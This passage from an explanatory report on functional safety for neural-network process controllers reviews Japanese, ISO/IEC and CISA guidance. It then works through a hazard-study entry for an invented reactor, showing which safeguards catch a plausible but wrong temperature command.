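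Japan's guidance is more specific. *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021, second edition), from the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, describes an "external safety mechanism" that uses conventional logic to correct or stop a machine-learning component's output. The mechanism acts if the output leaves a certain range or is inconsistent with another system's output. The second condition covers a wrong command that is within its limits, although the definition doesn't identify such commands as a separate class.

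The guidelines set four levels for how reliably a component must avoid dangerous misjudgements: 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1. An external safety mechanism lowers the requirement by one level, for example from 0.2 to 0.1, if engineers design it through a formal safety assessment and keep it running at all times. Under this wording, a mechanism that only checks whether commands are within the allowed range could apparently qualify, even though it would miss every plausible but wrong command. A stricter rule would allow the reduction only for the kinds of error the mechanism can detect.

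The guidelines distinguish this mechanism from independent safety systems such as interlocks, which protect the plant regardless of what the AI does. They also prohibit using a machine-learning component for a safety function at safety integrity level (SIL) 2 or above. The levels run from 1 to 4, and a SIL 1 function may fail, on average, 1% to 10% of the times the plant needs it. The guidelines treat an ensemble of networks as a single component on the grounds that redundancy is currently difficult to achieve with several machine-learning components, which is consistent with the evidence on shared errors.

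Yokogawa says one of its managers and one from ENEOS Materials worked together on the committee that wrote these guidelines. The published examples include an assessment by Yokogawa and JSR, which then owned the ENEOS Materials business. The people writing the guidelines therefore had practical experience with such systems, but also an interest in making them easier to adopt.

International work on AI and functional safety is still at an early stage. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) is a technical report, so it provides information, not binding requirements. Its scope includes using conventional safety functions to protect equipment controlled by AI, which is the arrangement a neural process controller needs. In a planned successor, TS 22440, Part 2 will give guidance on this arrangement and Part 3 will give examples. The comment period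 for the committee draft of Part 3 closed in April 2026. The scopes of TR 5469 and Part 2 do not mention wrong outputs that stay within limits.

In voluntary guidance published on 3 December 2025, CISA advises plant owners to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, keep conventional automation or manual control available, and include ways of bypassing the AI in their safety procedures. It advises caution with AI that controls a process directly, because problems can escalate before operators notice. It also recommends training staff to check AI outputs against alternative sensors.

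CISA's guidance comes close to describing this problem but doesn't name it. CISA warns that AI can produce a "plausible, but false" response, but the warning is mainly about language models giving operators false information. It also recommends error-checking to keep an AI agent's outputs "within the expected bounds", but a plausible but wrong command is already within those bounds. CISA's advice on alternative sensors is more useful here, because these sensors can show that the plant's actual state differs from the one the network's command is based on.

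Wiggins and Hume name the problem most clearly, though in slides rather than a standard. They define foreseeable misbehaviour as including "errors within the constraints of the system". Their example appears to be a robot vacuum cleaner that spends too long on one piece of carpet or repeatedly misses another. They recommend assessing how severe such behaviour would be, how often it might occur, and whether anything could detect and limit it. They also point out that continued learning can change how often the safety system has to act, so the original assessment eventually stops being valid. This would have applied to BCOOLER, which retrained its networks every day.

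### A completed hazard-study row

The following hazard-study entry treats a plausible but wrong command as a separate deviation. It assumes the invented reactor has a safety filter, a trip at 360 K that immediately cools the jacket to 330 K, and a relief device.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Part of the plant | Reactor jacket, with a temperature command from a neural network |
| Deviation | Command too high for the present heat release, but within 330–350 K and the rate limit |
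| Cause | The network learned to send 344 K on days when the reaction released 150 kW at 350 K, and sends it again when the reaction releases 200 kW |
| Consequence | The reactor passes 360 K after about 58 minutes and reaches the dangerous temperature of 380 K after about 70. The vessel may burst or release its contents. |
| Safeguards that do not count | Clamp and rate limit; safety filter using the network's sensors and heat estimate; operator response to the 360 K alarm |
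| Safeguards that count | Trip with its own thermometer, logic and emergency coolant valve; relief device sized for this runaway |
| Actions | Lower the trip to 357 K and the alarm to 354 K. Make the trip stop the feed as well. Give the filter a separate measurement of heat release. |

The clamp and rate limit get no credit because the command passes both. The filter may well stop the runaway, but a wrong heat estimate could cause errors in both the filter and the network. The alarm sounds too late for cooling at the permitted rate to work. Moving it to 354 K would give the operator about 17 minutes before the new trip point, still less than the recommended 20 to 30, so the study should not count the alarm even then.

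The trip counts as a separate protection only if it doesn't depend on the equipment used for normal control. If its emergency coolant comes from the same pump as the normal supply, a pump failure disables both. The relief device doesn't prevent the runaway, and the plant needs somewhere safe to send whatever the device releases.

The trip setting matters because conditions change. With the expected heat release and a clean jacket, instant full cooling works up to 364.7 K. If the reaction releases 10% more heat and fouling reduces heat transfer by 20%, it works only up to about 360 K, so a trip at that temperature has no margin. At 357 K, full cooling still removes about 540 kW, more than the roughly 443 kW the reaction releases.

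Counting the wrong safeguards can make the plant look far safer than it is. If the network starts this runaway once every ten years and the trip fails one time in 20, the reactor reaches 380 K about once every 200 years. If the study also credited the clamp, the filter and the alarm with a tenfold reduction each, the estimate for the same plant would be once every 200,000 years.
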